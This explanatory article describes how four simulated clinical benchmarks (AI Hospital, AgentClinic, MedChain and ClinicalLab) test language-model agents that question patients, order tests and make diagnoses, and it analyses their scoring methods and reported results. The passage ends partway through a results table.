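# Simulated clinical workflow benchmarks for language-model agents: AI Hospital, AgentClinic, MedChain and ClinicalLab

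## What do these benchmarks test that a medical exam does not?

A simulated clinical workflow benchmark tests whether an AI system can work through a medical case in steps, as a doctor does during a visit. Depending on the benchmark, the system chooses a hospital department, questions the patient, orders tests, names a diagnosis or proposes treatment. The system is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that answers in text. Four of these benchmarks first appeared in 2024: AI Hospital, AgentClinic, MedChain and ClinicalLab. In AI Hospital, AgentClinic and MedChain, another language model plays the patient, and the model under test has to ask it questions to learn the patient's history. ClinicalLab's test set, ClinicalBench, covers a hospital visit from the choice of department to the treatment plan, but the model reads prepared parts of a written record instead of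 talking to a patient.

### One case in two formats

Take an invented patient. As an exam question, her case might read:

> A 42-year-old woman has had sharp chest pain on breathing in, and mild breathlessness, for two days. She came home from a ten-hour flight last week and takes a combined contraceptive pill. Her heart rate is 112 beats per minute. Her left calf is swollen and tender. A chest X-ray is normal. What is the most likely diagnosis? A: pneumonia. B: pulmonary embolism. C: collapsed lung. D: heart attack.

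The answer is B, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs. The flight, the pill and the calf all point to it, and the question includes all three. The candidate still has to recognise which facts matter and know which disease connects them.

In a consultation, the model starts with a single line: a 42-year-old woman with chest pain and breathlessness. She readily describes the pain, but she doesn't connect it with her flight, so she mentions the flight only if the model asks about recent travel. The calf comes up only if the model asks about her legs or requests a physical examination. A chest X-ray comes back normal, which could mislead a careless model. A CT scan of the lung arteries would show the clot, but the model has to think of ordering it without four options to choose from. A model that picks B at once in the exam could diagnose a strained muscle here because it never obtained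 the facts.

Medical exam benchmarks use static question answering, in which the model receives all the case information at once and has to give an answer. The best-known collection is MedQA. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) gathered its 12,723 English questions from US medical licensing exams and mock tests, each with four options, along with larger sets in Chinese. One sample question describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination. A single paragraph gives his sexual history, temperature, physical examination, urine chemistry, microscopy and a negative urine culture, and the model has to identify the cause, which is chlamydia. The best system tested in the paper answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly, compared with 25% for blind guessing. By November 2023, language models had reached 90.2% on US licensing questions, against a human pass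 mark of 60%, according to *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026).

The consultation version is an interactive test, in which the model receives only the information it requests. An LLM by itself turns one input into one reply, so a consultation needs software to run the exchange. The software gives the model a role and instructions, passes its question to the patient, adds the patient's reply to the conversation and calls the model again. A model run in this loop is called an agent, and the one playing the physician is the doctor agent.

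A doctor agent can miss relevant facts when it has to ask for them. Schmidgall and colleagues turned a sample of MedQA exam cases into consultations, with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, acting as the doctor. They then went through the dialogues by hand and counted how many of the relevant facts in the exam version had come out. The average was 67%, with 72% when the final diagnosis was right and 63% when it was wrong. The nine-point gap is in the expected direction but modest, and the model still had nearly two thirds of the facts in the cases it got wrong. Missing information probably explains part of the difficulty. Some of the rest may come from having to assemble a diagnosis from facts that arrive piecemeal, out of order and mixed with small talk.

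### Exams made of staged encounters

Medical schools have long watched students at work with patients as well as marking their written papers. In the older practical exams, students saw different patients and faced different examiners, so a mark could depend on what Fergus Gleeson, one of the reformers, called the "luck of the draw". Gleeson (2026) describes how the OSCE came to replace these exams in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*. An OSCE is a circuit of timed stations. Every candidate performs the same tasks at the same stations, and examiners mark against checklists they prepared beforehand. Ronald Harden and colleagues in Glasgow published a preliminary version in 1975. The first full OSCE ran in Dundee in June 1977, with 20 stations and more than 100 final-year students in one morning.

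Many stations need a standardized patient, who tells every candidate the same story. *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* (Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues, 2017) defines a standardized patient as a person trained to portray a patient "in realistic and repeatable ways". Realism and repeatability are in tension. High-stakes exams put repeatability first because each candidate deserves the same chance, while teaching gives the performer more freedom to respond to the individual student. Lewis and colleagues date the practice to 1964, but *Contextualizing the ASPE standards of best practice* (Wallace, Krebsbach and colleagues, 2026) dates it to the 1950s and credits the physicians Howard Barrows and Paula Stillman. Canada and the United States later added standardized patients to their national licensing exams.

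The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, still uses both written questions and staged encounters in PLAB, its test for doctors who qualified abroad. According to the GMC's *A guide to the PLAB test*, part 1 consists of 180 multiple-choice questions in three hours, and part 2 is an OSCE of 16 scenarios lasting eight minutes each. MedQA resembles part 1. AI Hospital, AgentClinic and MedChain attempt something like part 2, with the major limitation that a text-based patient cannot be physically examined. The United States permanently dropped a section of 12 live encounters from its licensing exam after the pandemic, a change Gleeson regrets.

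Some examiners also criticised the OSCE because they felt that checklists took away their freedom to judge, and one complained to Gleeson of "intellectual boredom". The criticism also applies to benchmarks, which need a marking scheme that treats every model alike. Such a scheme gives marks only for what its designers thought to include.

### Splitting a record among roles

Researchers build an interactive test by taking a closed case and hiding most of it. *AI Hospital* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure most clearly. It sorts each medical record into what the patient could say (symptoms, past illnesses, habits), what tests showed, and what the doctors concluded and did. In the invented case, the patient agent would have the facts about the pain, the flight and the pill. A second agent, the Examiner, would have the X-ray and CT scan and release a result only on request.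 A third, the Chief Physician, would have the entire record, including the diagnosis and treatment, and use it to grade the doctor agent's final report. The doctor agent has none of the record and begins with the patient's opening complaint.

AgentClinic has the same design but uses different names for the roles. A measurement agent returns test results, and a moderator compares the final diagnosis with the correct one. Schmidgall and colleagues call their case file an OSCE template. GPT-4 filled it in from the source question or record, and the researchers checked every case by hand. The doctor agent receives a brief objective, such as evaluating a patient with chest pain, and in most experiments has 20 turns before it must give a diagnosis. Ordering a test uses a turn, just as asking a question does, so the agent cannot order every test.

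*MedChain* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also withholds the diagnosis from its patient agent, which is modelled on standardized patients. It adds a chain of five stages: referral to a specialty, history-taking, examination, diagnosis and treatment. The model's own output from each stage becomes input to the next, whereas an ordinary exam starts afresh with every question. If the model sends the woman with the clot to orthopaedics because her leg hurts, later stages have to build on that decision.

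*ClinicalLab* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides the patient record by task in its benchmark, ClinicalBench. The model chooses a department from the chief complaint alone. For a preliminary diagnosis it also receives the medical history and physical examination, and for the final diagnosis it has the full case and its earlier diagnostic reasoning. The model therefore starts with partial information but never has to decide what to ask. It would not have to ask about the flight, for example, because the medical history would come with the task.

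The record of a closed case contains only what the original doctor looked for. AI Hospital's Examiner reports no abnormality when it finds no result for a requested test, so a model can receive a false finding if it reasonably orders a test that the original doctor did not. Suppose the invented patient's doctor went straight to the CT scan. A doctor agent that sensibly ordered an ultrasound of the swollen leg would be told that the leg was normal, although it probably contained a clot.

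### Turning answers into numbers

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases that the model gets right. AgentClinic mainly uses accuracy, and ClinicalBench uses it to score the choice of department and the preliminary and final diagnoses.

Accuracy is a poor measure when the answer is a list. Suppose the invented patient's record names pulmonary embolism and deep vein thrombosis (the clot in the leg), while the doctor agent names pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and pleurisy. The two lists contain four different conditions, and only one appears on both.

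- Precision is the share of the model's items that are correct: 1/3, or 0.33.
- Recall is the share of the reference items that the model found: 1/2, or 0.50.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.40. It is high only when both are high.
- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared items by all distinct items in either list: 1/4, or 0.25.

Fan and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 for lists of diseases, while Liu and colleagues use IoU in the referral, history-taking and treatment stages. For any single case, either F1 or IoU can be calculated from the other, since F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). IoU is lower unless the match is perfect or there is no overlap. An F1 of 0.40 and an IoU of 0.25 can describe the same answer, so the higher F1 does not mean better performance.

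Both measures penalize indiscriminate guessing. If the doctor agent added ten more diseases and one of them was deep vein thrombosis, recall would rise to 1, but IoU would fall to 2/13, or 0.15. Neither measure accounts for how dangerous a missed diagnosis is. A model that found the clot in the leg but missed the one in the lungs would score the same as a model that did the reverse, though the clot in the lungs is more likely to kill the patient.

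### The four benchmarks side by side

In the table below, MedChain's 12,163 cases include those for training and validation, and only about a fifth are in the test set. AgentClinic's 749 multilingual cases are versions of its MedQA cases, not 749 additional patients. AI Hospital and MedChain both draw on iiYi, a Chinese website where doctors can read case records, so they are not fully independent of each other. Yan and colleagues used private hospital records for ClinicalBench to avoid material that a model might have seen in training. AgentClinic's exam cases carry that risk, but they allow a useful comparison because the same case exists as a static question and as a consultation.

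| | AI Hospital | AgentClinic | MedChain | ClinicalLab (ClinicalBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described by | Fan and colleagues | Schmidgall and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
| First public version | Preprint, February 2024 | Preprint, May 2024; journal article in *npj Digital Medicine*, April 2026 | Preprint, December 2024 | Preprint, June 2024 |
| Cases and source | 506 records from iiYi | 215 from MedQA; 120 from *New England Journal of Medicine* case challenges; 260 specialist cases from the exam dataset MedMCQA; 749 multilingual versions; further cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified US hospital records | 12,163 records from iiYi | 1,500 private records from top-grade Chinese hospitals, ten for each of 150 diseases |
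| Language | Chinese | English, with one subset in seven languages | Chinese | Chinese, with an English translation |
| Patient dialogue | Yes | Yes | Yes, in history-taking | No |
| Chained stages | No; one consultation ends in a report | No; one consultation ends in a diagnosis | Yes, five | Partly; later diagnostic tasks use earlier diagnostic answers, but not the chosen department |
| Departments | Surgery, internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, paediatrics, ear, nose and throat, others | Nine specialties in the specialist subset | 19 specialties | 24 departments |

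## How does AI Hospital test a model that must question a patient?

Fan and colleagues call AI Hospital's cases and scoring rules the Multi-View Medical Evaluation (MVME) benchmark. It scores symptom collection, test selection and diagnosis separately, which should help show where a consultation went wrong.

### One session, step by step

GPT-3.5, an older and weaker OpenAI model than GPT-4, plays the patient and the Examiner, and GPT-4 plays the Chief Physician. For each case, GPT-4 also invents a background and temperament for the patient that fit the record, and writes the chief complaint, which is the patient's short opening statement. The model under test plays only the doctor. It is instructed to ask many questions, gather enough information before making a diagnosis, and request tests when necessary. It should finish with a specific disease, the reasons for it and a treatment plan.

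After the chief complaint, the doctor agent starts asking questions. The patient agent is told to reply colloquially, as briefly as possible, and with only the main information. The woman in the example above might therefore not mention her flight in response to a general question such as "Is there anything else?"

The doctor agent orders tests through the patient agent. If the doctor suggests a CT scan, the patient asks the Examiner for one. The Examiner first identifies the tests named in the request and rejects the request if it finds none, so the doctor agent has to name a specific test. Fan and colleagues tested this step with 50 vague requests, such as one for the most recent examination details, and the Examiner rejected all of them. For each named test, the Examiner returns the result from the patient's record, or reports "no abnormalities" if the record lacks that test. The patient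 agent then repeats the results to the doctor.

The patient agent ends the conversation once the doctor agent has given it a diagnosis, the reasons and a treatment plan, so a doctor agent that gives these early can't ask any more questions. Otherwise, the session stops after a preset number of rounds.

The doctor agent then writes a report in five parts: symptoms, examinations, diagnosis, rationale and treatment plan. The Chief Physician compares each part with the record and marks it from 1 to 4. For the diagnosis, 4 means complete agreement, 3 means basically correct, 2 means partial agreement with errors, and 1 means completely wrong. Fan and colleagues convert the marks to a scale from 0 to 100. Some of their averages are below 25, so a mark of 1 must count as 0. If the steps are even, a 2 becomes 33 and a 3 becomes 67.

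The marks for diagnosis, rationale and treatment are not independent, because the prompt tells the Chief Physician that a wrong diagnosis necessarily means poor agreement on the other two. Treatment marks may also be too low because, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, their scheme doesn't allow for a reasonable treatment other than the one in the record.

### The 506 records

Fan and colleagues had physicians review the records from iiYi and dropped those with missing information or other defects, which left 506. Of these, 180 are from surgery, 153 from internal medicine, and 94 from obstetrics and gynaecology. Only 29 are from paediatrics, 23 from ear, nose and throat, and 27 from other departments. The three largest groups make up 84% of the total, so the overall score is a poor measure of how a model would do with children.

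Hospital doctors then checked a sample of 50 records, five from each of ten subspecialties. They judged whether the diagnosis, the rationale and the treatment were fundamentally correct or obviously wrong, and 47 records (94%) passed on all three. With so small a sample, the share of faulty records in the whole set could plausibly be between about 2% and 16%. The doctors did not assess whether each record contains every test that another competent doctor might order.

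### What the models scored

Fan and colleagues add a second score for the diagnosis that relies less on GPT-4's judgement. They extract every disease named in the doctor agent's diagnosis and in the record, and link each one to its entry in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's standard classification of diseases, so different names for the same illness should count as a match. They then compute precision, recall and F1 from the two lists. They do not score symptoms or tests this way because they found no ready-made tools for linking those to standard entries.

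The table gives the main results from the 2024 preprint. F1 comes from the disease lists, and the other columns are the Chief Physician's marks on the 0–100 scale. In the model names, 13B and 34B mean 13 billion and 34 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network).

| Doctor agent | Symptoms | Examinations | Diagnosis | Rationale | Treatment | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan (13B) | 52.56 | 21.06 | 19.50 | 17.40 | 13.97 | 14.28 |
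| HuatuoGPT-II (13B) | 61.06 | 24.43 | 20.03 | 20.03 | 14.23 | 16.85 |
| HuatuoGPT-II (34B) | 68.43 | 30.30 | 25.20 | 27.46 | 21.33 | 22.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.39 | 31.03 | 23.90 | 24.43 | 17.73 | 25.37 |
| Wenxin-4.0 | 67.79 | 30.43 | 26.23 | 26.46 | 22.00 | 25.91 |
| Qwen-Max | 61.69 | 26.60 | 26.46 | 28.76 | 24.90 | 29.56 |
| GPT-4 | 69.03 | 25.10 | 29.36 | 30.76 | 26.93 | 30.26 |
| GPT-4, one-step | 100 | 100 | 58.89 | 66.59 | 53.16 | 46.88 |

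GPT-4 scored highest on diagnosis, but it beat Qwen-Max by only 2.9 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 2.6. HuatuoGPT-II is the only model in the table built specifically for medicine. Its larger version nearly matched GPT-4 at collecting symptoms and was four points behind on diagnosis. Fan and colleagues left out other medical models because many had lost the ability to follow instructions during specialised training and could not hold the conversation.

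The last row is the one-step baseline, in which GPT-4 received everything the patient could say and all the test results at once, then wrote the same kind of report. It scores 100 for symptoms and examinations because it was given that information. Fan and colleagues treat this row as an upper bound and report that interactive models reached less than half of it on diagnosis, rationale and treatment. Interactive GPT-4 reached 49.9%, 46% and 51% of it, respectively, so "about half" is more accurate for that model.

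The "half" figure depends on where the scale starts. In the original marks, GPT-4's average for diagnosis was about 1.9 in conversation, slightly below "partial agreement with errors", and 2.8 with the full record, slightly below "basically correct". That is a large difference, but 1.9 is about two-thirds of 2.8, not half. On F1, interactive GPT-4 reached 65% of the baseline.

The F1 scores also look worse than they are because many records list several diseases. Interactive GPT-4 named 1.52 diseases per case with a precision of 50%, so it got about 0.76 right. Its recall was 22%, which implies that the average record lists about three and a half diseases. A doctor agent that correctly named just one disease per patient would have an F1 of about 44, which is below the one-step baseline. Much of GPT-4's shortfall in conversation came from recall (22% against 39%), while its precision was closer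 to the baseline (50% against 59%). Some of the conditions it left out would have been secondary to the reason for the visit.

### Missing tests and missing questions

GPT-4 received the lowest mark for diagnosis in 219 of the 506 cases. Fan and colleagues went through these failures by hand and sorted them into three groups:

- In 99 cases (45%), GPT-4 did not order a test that it needed. It missed one patient's gallstones, for example, because it never recommended an abdominal ultrasound.
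- In 68 cases (31%), it reached the wrong conclusion even with the symptoms and test results in hand.
- In 52 cases (24%), it diagnosed a complication and missed the disease behind it. One patient had swollen soft tissue in the feet, and GPT-4 did not ask the further questions that could have pointed to diabetes.

Better questions or tests might have changed the answer in the first and last groups, which make up about two thirds of the failures. The large share of missed tests fits how rarely GPT-4 consulted the Examiner. In a sample of 50 dialogues, it averaged roughly eight exchanges per case with the patient (378 in total) and one with the Examiner (61 in total).

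Fan and colleagues also plotted the information scores against the diagnostic scores and found that they rise together almost linearly. This is weaker evidence than the failure analysis because each point is a whole system, and a stronger model may be better at both questioning and reasoning without one causing the other. The plot cannot show whether a model would have diagnosed a particular patient correctly if it had asked one more question.

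### Later runs

Other researchers have since run newer models on the same cases. *MEDCO* (Wei, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used AI Hospital's records to develop a training system for medical students, and tested several models as untrained "students" for comparison. *A Preliminary Study of o1 in Medicine* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. *Empowering Medical Multi-Agents with Clinical Consultation Flow for Dynamic Diagnosis* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 and retested Qwen-Max. The table gives the diagnosis scores, with the 1–4 marks from *MEDCO* converted to the 0–100 scale.

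| Run | Cases | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, 2024 | 506 | GPT-3.5 23.9; GPT-4 29.4 |
| Wei and colleagues, August 2024 | 247 | GPT-3.5 32.0; GPT-4o-mini 37.8; Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41.6 |
| Xie and colleagues, September 2024 | 200 | GPT-3.5 35.8; GPT-4 44.2; o1 45.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, March 2025 | 506 | GPT-4 31.6; Qwen-Max 32.9; DeepSeek-V3 36.6 |

GPT-4 scored 29.4 in the original run and 44.2 in the run by Xie and colleagues. That 14.8-point difference is far larger than the 0.9 points between GPT-4 and o1 within the same run. The cases, the model versions and sometimes the graders changed between runs, so only comparisons within a row are reasonably safe. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the grader, and Wei and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also one of the models they tested.

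Within those limits, progress was slow. In the same study, o1 clearly beat GPT-4 on medical exam questions, but the two scored almost the same in AI Hospital. Xie and colleagues attribute this partly to o1 sometimes mixing other languages into its side of a Chinese consultation. All these models are well behind those of late 2026, so their scores do not indicate how a current model would perform.

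### What the gap can mean

The difference between the one-step and interactive scores may reflect poor questioning. The best evidence for this comes from Wang and colleagues, who changed how a model questioned patients without changing the model. They had Qwen-Max work through history-taking, examination and diagnosis in turn, choosing each action from a list based on a medical textbook. It could return to an earlier phase if it needed more information. Its examination score rose from 35.24 to 63.31 and its diagnosis score from 32.87 to 49.80.

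Unguided consultations mostly ended after four or five turns, while guided ones most often took eight. (Fan and colleagues' dialogues were longer, though the two papers may count turns differently.) When Wang and colleagues guided only one phase at a time, guiding the examination phase helped most on four of the five measures, and guiding the diagnosis phase helped least. Qwen-Max evidently had the medical knowledge for many of the diagnoses it missed without guidance, but it had ended the consultations too soon.

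The patient agent probably accounts for some of the gap as well. Human reviewers judged nearly all its answers relevant and honest, but honest answers can still be incomplete, and the agent is instructed to be brief. It also relays test results from the Examiner to the doctor and could shorten them, whereas a real doctor would read the report directly.

When a test is missing from the record, the Examiner replies "no abnormalities". This can lower only the interactive score, because the one-step model does not order tests. In *DynamicDx* (2026), which tests diagnosis from video, the software instead marks such a test "not performed / not available" and instructs the model not to infer a result. This avoids false reassurance, although the model still lacks the information.

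The one-step baseline has another advantage, unrelated to the patient, because the full record shows which tests the original doctor chose to order. A CT scan of the lung arteries, for example, suggests that the doctor suspected a clot, whatever the scan showed. Part of the gap therefore reflects the difference between starting an investigation and reading a finished one.

Fan and colleagues also ran the full-record baseline only with GPT-4, so comparing it with Qwen-Max's consultation mixes the effect of asking questions with the difference between the two models. *Hx2Dx* (2026) avoids this problem by testing the same model on each case in two ways, once through conversation and once from a single prompt with the patient's whole script and every available test result, including images. The same grader marks both answers.

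## How does AgentClinic work, and what do models score on it?

Schmidgall and colleagues compared models' scores on the MedQA exam with their scores in AgentClinic's consultations and concluded that exam scores only weakly predict consultation scores. A model can fail a consultation for reasons that have little to do with medicine, so whether this result reflects clinical skill depends on how the software runs the consultation.

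The scores below come from the journal article of April 2026. Schmidgall and colleagues had tested seven models in a revised version of the preprint, and those models have the same scores in the article. The article adds four models trained for medicine, a small comparison with physicians, and a count of the relevant facts that came out in conversation. The preprint also reported that OpenAI's o1-preview "dramatically outperforms all models", but it had "XX" in place of the score, and o1-preview is not among the article's 11 models.

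### The case file

Schmidgall and colleagues published one AgentClinic case file in full. It describes a man with the same illness as the woman in the earlier example.

| Part of the file | Contents in the published case | Agent that receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Evaluate and diagnose a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath | Doctor agent |
| Patient actor | Man of 45; sudden tightness across the chest and breathlessness while walking his dog this morning, somewhat better when sitting; high blood pressure and blood lipids; smokes half a pack a day; no cough, fever or leg swelling | Patient agent |
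| Physical examination | Heart rate 102, breathing rate 20, blood pressure 145/90, temperature 36.8°C; clear lungs, normal heart sounds | Measurement agent |
| Test results | Normal electrocardiogram (ECG), chest X-ray and troponin; raised D-dimer; clot in the right lung on a CT scan of the lung arteries | Measurement agent |
| Correct diagnosis | Pulmonary embolism | Moderator |

The file probably contains more than the exam question did, because a question that asks for the diagnosis is unlikely to include a CT scan that shows it. Schmidgall and colleagues write that the measurement agent holds results "expected of a patient with their particular condition", which suggests that GPT-4 supplied some of them when it filled in the file. A doctor agent can therefore order a decisive test whose result was not in the exam question.

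In the main experiments, GPT-4 plays the patient, the measurement agent and the moderator, whichever model plays the doctor. When other models played the patient, GPT-4's score as the doctor fell from 52% to 48% or 46%. The software can also instruct the patient or doctor agent to act out a bias, or give the doctor agent tools such as a textbook search, but the main scores come from runs without them.

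### From the first question to "Diagnosis Ready"

The following consultation is invented, but it uses the facts of the published case and the instructions that Schmidgall and colleagues gave their agents.

The doctor agent receives the objective, the number of questions it may ask and the number it has already asked. To order a test, it writes "Request Test:" and the name of the test. To finish, it writes "Diagnosis Ready:" and the name of a disease.

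The doctor agent starts by asking when the pain began. The patient agent may answer in one to three sentences, must not name its disease, and should describe symptoms only if the doctor asks. It replies that the pain and breathlessness came on suddenly this morning while the patient was out with the dog. The doctor agent then asks about smoking and learns that the patient smokes half a pack a day. A middle-aged smoker with a tight chest could be having a heart attack, so the doctor agent requests an ECG. The software passes this request to the measurement agent, which returns a normal tracing. Troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, is also normal.

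A heart attack now looks less likely. The doctor agent requests a D-dimer test, which detects fragments of dissolving clots, and the result is raised. It then requests a CT scan of the lung arteries, which shows the clot. After six of its 20 turns, it writes "Diagnosis Ready: pulmonary embolism", and the consultation ends.

The moderator then answers only yes or no to whether the diagnosis and the correct one are the same disease. The abbreviation "PE" should also earn a yes. Unlike AI Hospital's four-point scale, this scoring gives no partial marks, and it gives no credit for good questions, sensible tests or treatment. A doctor agent that reached the same diagnosis by ordering the CT scan on its first turn, without asking the man anything, would get the same score.

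A doctor agent could also reason well and still fail. If it told the patient that he needed a CT scan but left out the command, the message would go to the patient agent, which has no results to give. If it requested an ultrasound of the legs, which is not in the file, the measurement agent's instructions allow it to reply "Normal Readings", the same false reassurance that AI Hospital's Examiner can give. If it kept asking questions until its turns ran out, the case could end without a diagnosis.

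### Where the other cases come from

The MIMIC-IV cases use laboratory results from real hospital patients. When the doctor agent requests a blood count, it gets a long list of mostly unremarkable values and has to find the ones that matter. These patients are not typical of a hospital, however. Of about 40,000 patients in the database, some 34,000 had several diagnoses. Schmidgall and colleagues needed a single correct answer for each case, so they took the first 200 of the roughly 6,000 patients with only one diagnosis.

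AgentClinic takes its 120 image cases at random from 932 case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each challenge is a puzzle for doctors, with a picture, a list of possible answers and a diagnosis confirmed by pathology. AgentClinic leaves out the list of answers. The picture may be a photograph of the patient, a scan or a tissue sample.

The specialist cases come from MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They cover specialist subjects but are not necessarily of specialist difficulty. For the language set, GPT-4 translated MedQA cases into Chinese, French, Hindi, Korean, Persian and Spanish, and native speakers corrected the translations. The speakers were not required to have medical training, so they could have missed errors in clinical terms. Each language has 107 cases, about half as many as the main MedQA set.

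### Scores on exam cases and hospital records

The table gives the share of cases in which each model reached the correct diagnosis within 20 turns.

| Doctor agent | MedQA cases (%) | MIMIC-IV cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | 42.9 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | 58.3 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4 | 51.6 | 34.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.1 | 29.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 24.0 |
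| MedLlama3-8B (medical) | 31.4 | 29.7 |
| Meditron-70B (medical) | 29.1 | 25.5 |
| PMC-Llama-7B (medical) | 23.6 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in 2024, scored highest on both sets. Its score on the MedQA cases has a margin of error of six or seven points, so its lead over OpenBioLLM could be due to chance. Three physicians who worked under the same rules averaged 54%, but their scores varied too much for that average to serve as a human standard.

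Nine of the 11 models did worse on the hospital records. A plausible reason is that exam writers choose facts that point to the answer, while many of a real patient's blood test results don't help with the diagnosis. The MedQA questions may also have been in the models' training data. The models still rank in a broadly similar order in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). This consistency across two quite different sources of cases may partly reflect how well models handle the consultation format, since a model that has trouble with the format would do badly on both.

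### Images, specialties and languages

On the image cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 37.2% when it had the image from the start and 35.4% when it had to request it. GPT-4 scored 27.7% and 25.4%, GPT-4o 21.4% and 19.1%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 8.0% and 6.1%. Having to request the image lowered each model's score by only about two points, or two to three cases out of 120, so the main difficulty was evidently making the diagnosis rather than remembering to look at the image.

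Claude also had the highest average on the specialist cases, 66.7%, ahead of GPT-4 at 55.7% and GPT-3.5 at 51.8%. Claude's scores ranged from 53.3% in psychiatry to 78.3% in internal medicine, while GPT-4's ranged from 32.3% in emergency medicine to 68.5% in gynaecology. With about 29 cases per specialty, one case changes a score by more than three points, so most of the ranking by specialty is too uncertain to use.

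The language results are stranger because the same language affected models differently. Claude was fairly steady, scoring 53.2% in English and 42.9% in Chinese, its weakest language. GPT-4 fell from 40.2% in English to 11.2% in Chinese. GPT-3.5 scored almost as high in Korean (35.4%) as in English (36.3%), but only 1.9% in Persian (two of 107 patients). GPT-4o scored 28.9% in Hindi and 3.7% in Korean.

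The doctor agent's instructions may explain why GPT-4o scored so much lower than GPT-3.5 in Korean. They require the agent to give its commands in the language of the consultation. A model that understood the patient but wrote a command in a form the software did not recognise would get no test results, or would never register a diagnosis. So large a gap in medical knowledge seems unlikely, but readers cannot tell from the accuracy alone which problem caused the low score.

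### Do exam scores predict consultation scores?

Every model scored lower in AgentClinic than on the MedQA exam. In the most extreme case, accuracy fell to less than a tenth of the exam score. This must have been Llama 2, since its 4.5% in AgentClinic is the only score low enough, so it must have scored above 45% on the exam. On their project page, Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that static tests "dramatically overestimate clinical competence".

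Some of the drop in score from exam to consultation comes from removing the multiple-choice options. Suppose a model can answer a share *k* of the exam questions without guessing and picks at random among four options on the rest. Its exam score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. For a score of 45%, *k* is about 27%, so about 18 of the 45 points come from lucky guesses. In a consultation, a blind guess is almost never right because the model has to name one disease out of thousands.

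Multiple-choice options help even a model that isn't guessing blindly, because they rule out most wrong answers. When GPT-4 got an image case wrong, its diagnosis was on the journal's list of possible answers 60% of the time. The other 40% of its errors, about 29% of all image cases, were diagnoses that a multiple-choice question would not have let it choose.

Guessing cannot explain all of Llama 2's result, because a fall from 27% to 4.5% is still very large. The command format probably matters. OpenBioLLM-70B, which its developers built on Llama 3, scored 58.3% on the MedQA cases, while Llama 3 70B itself scored 19.0%. Extra medical training may account for part of that 39-point difference, but probably not all of it. When Schmidgall and colleagues added an instruction to reason step by step, Llama 3's accuracy on a smaller set of cases rose from 21.4% to 35.5%. The instruction contained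 no medical facts, but it twice reminded the model to use the phrase "Diagnosis Ready". The reasoning may have helped too, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reminder.

A model also has to give its diagnosis within a set number of turns, which an exam question does not require. When Schmidgall and colleagues cut the limit from 20 turns to 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 52% to 25%, partly because it often gave no diagnosis.

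However, if the case files contain decisive test results that the exam questions lacked, the consultation is easier in that respect, and having to ask for information may reduce accuracy by more than the drop in scores. AgentClinic's comparison has no one-step baseline like AI Hospital's, which would help to separate these effects. The drop from exam to consultation therefore combines the effects of losing the answer options, handling the format and having to question a patient.

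The claim that exam scores are a poor predictor is about the order of the models, and it rests on 11 of them. These are not independent observations, because six belong to Meta's Llama family or descend from it, and three come from OpenAI. Even if they were independent, the uncertainty would be large. If the observed correlation were 0.3, which most people would call weak, the 95% confidence interval for 11 models would run from about −0.37 to 0.76, so the true relation could be fairly strong or slightly negative. For the preprint's seven models, it would run from −0.59 to 0.86.

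Format problems alone could also weaken the correlation. If Llama 3 has the medical knowledge but omits the closing phrase, it falls in the AgentClinic ranking but not in the exam ranking. Leaked exam questions would have a similar effect, because they would raise the exam scores of only the models trained on them. Schmidgall and colleagues take the weak correlation as some evidence that leakage is not a problem. It may show that memorised answers are of little use in a consultation, but it is also what we would expect if some exam scores were inflated.

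The AgentClinic paper compares its result with research showing that US licensing exam scores poorly predict how well young doctors perform in their training posts. The parallel is imperfect because all those doctors had passed the exam, and excluding the weakest candidates usually weakens a correlation. The models tested on AgentClinic, however, ranged from very weak to strong.

A good exam score did not guarantee that a model from 2023 or 2024 could carry a consultation through to the right diagnosis. That matters to anyone who wants to build a system that talks to patients, even though the results do not establish that the failures were clinical.

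### Newer models

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) reran AgentClinic for *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical benchmarks published in May 2026, using 107 cases and the original limit of 20 turns. They changed AgentClinic's prompts more than those of any other benchmark, adding instructions "to prevent common model failures". They also labelled the patient's replies so that models could tell them from the software's reminders of how many turns were left. These changes support the suspicion that the original format confused some models. Two newer models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, did the grading, which again meant deciding whether the model's diagnosis and the correct one named the same disease.

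Warner and colleagues rank models by win rate, the average share of the other models that a model beats on each benchmark. On the open-ended benchmarks, which include AgentClinic, they tested 12 models:

| Model | Win rate, open-ended benchmarks | Win rate, exam-style and other verifiable benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Baichuan-M3 (medical) | 0.57 | 0.60 |
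| gpt-oss-120b | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.52 | 0.60 |
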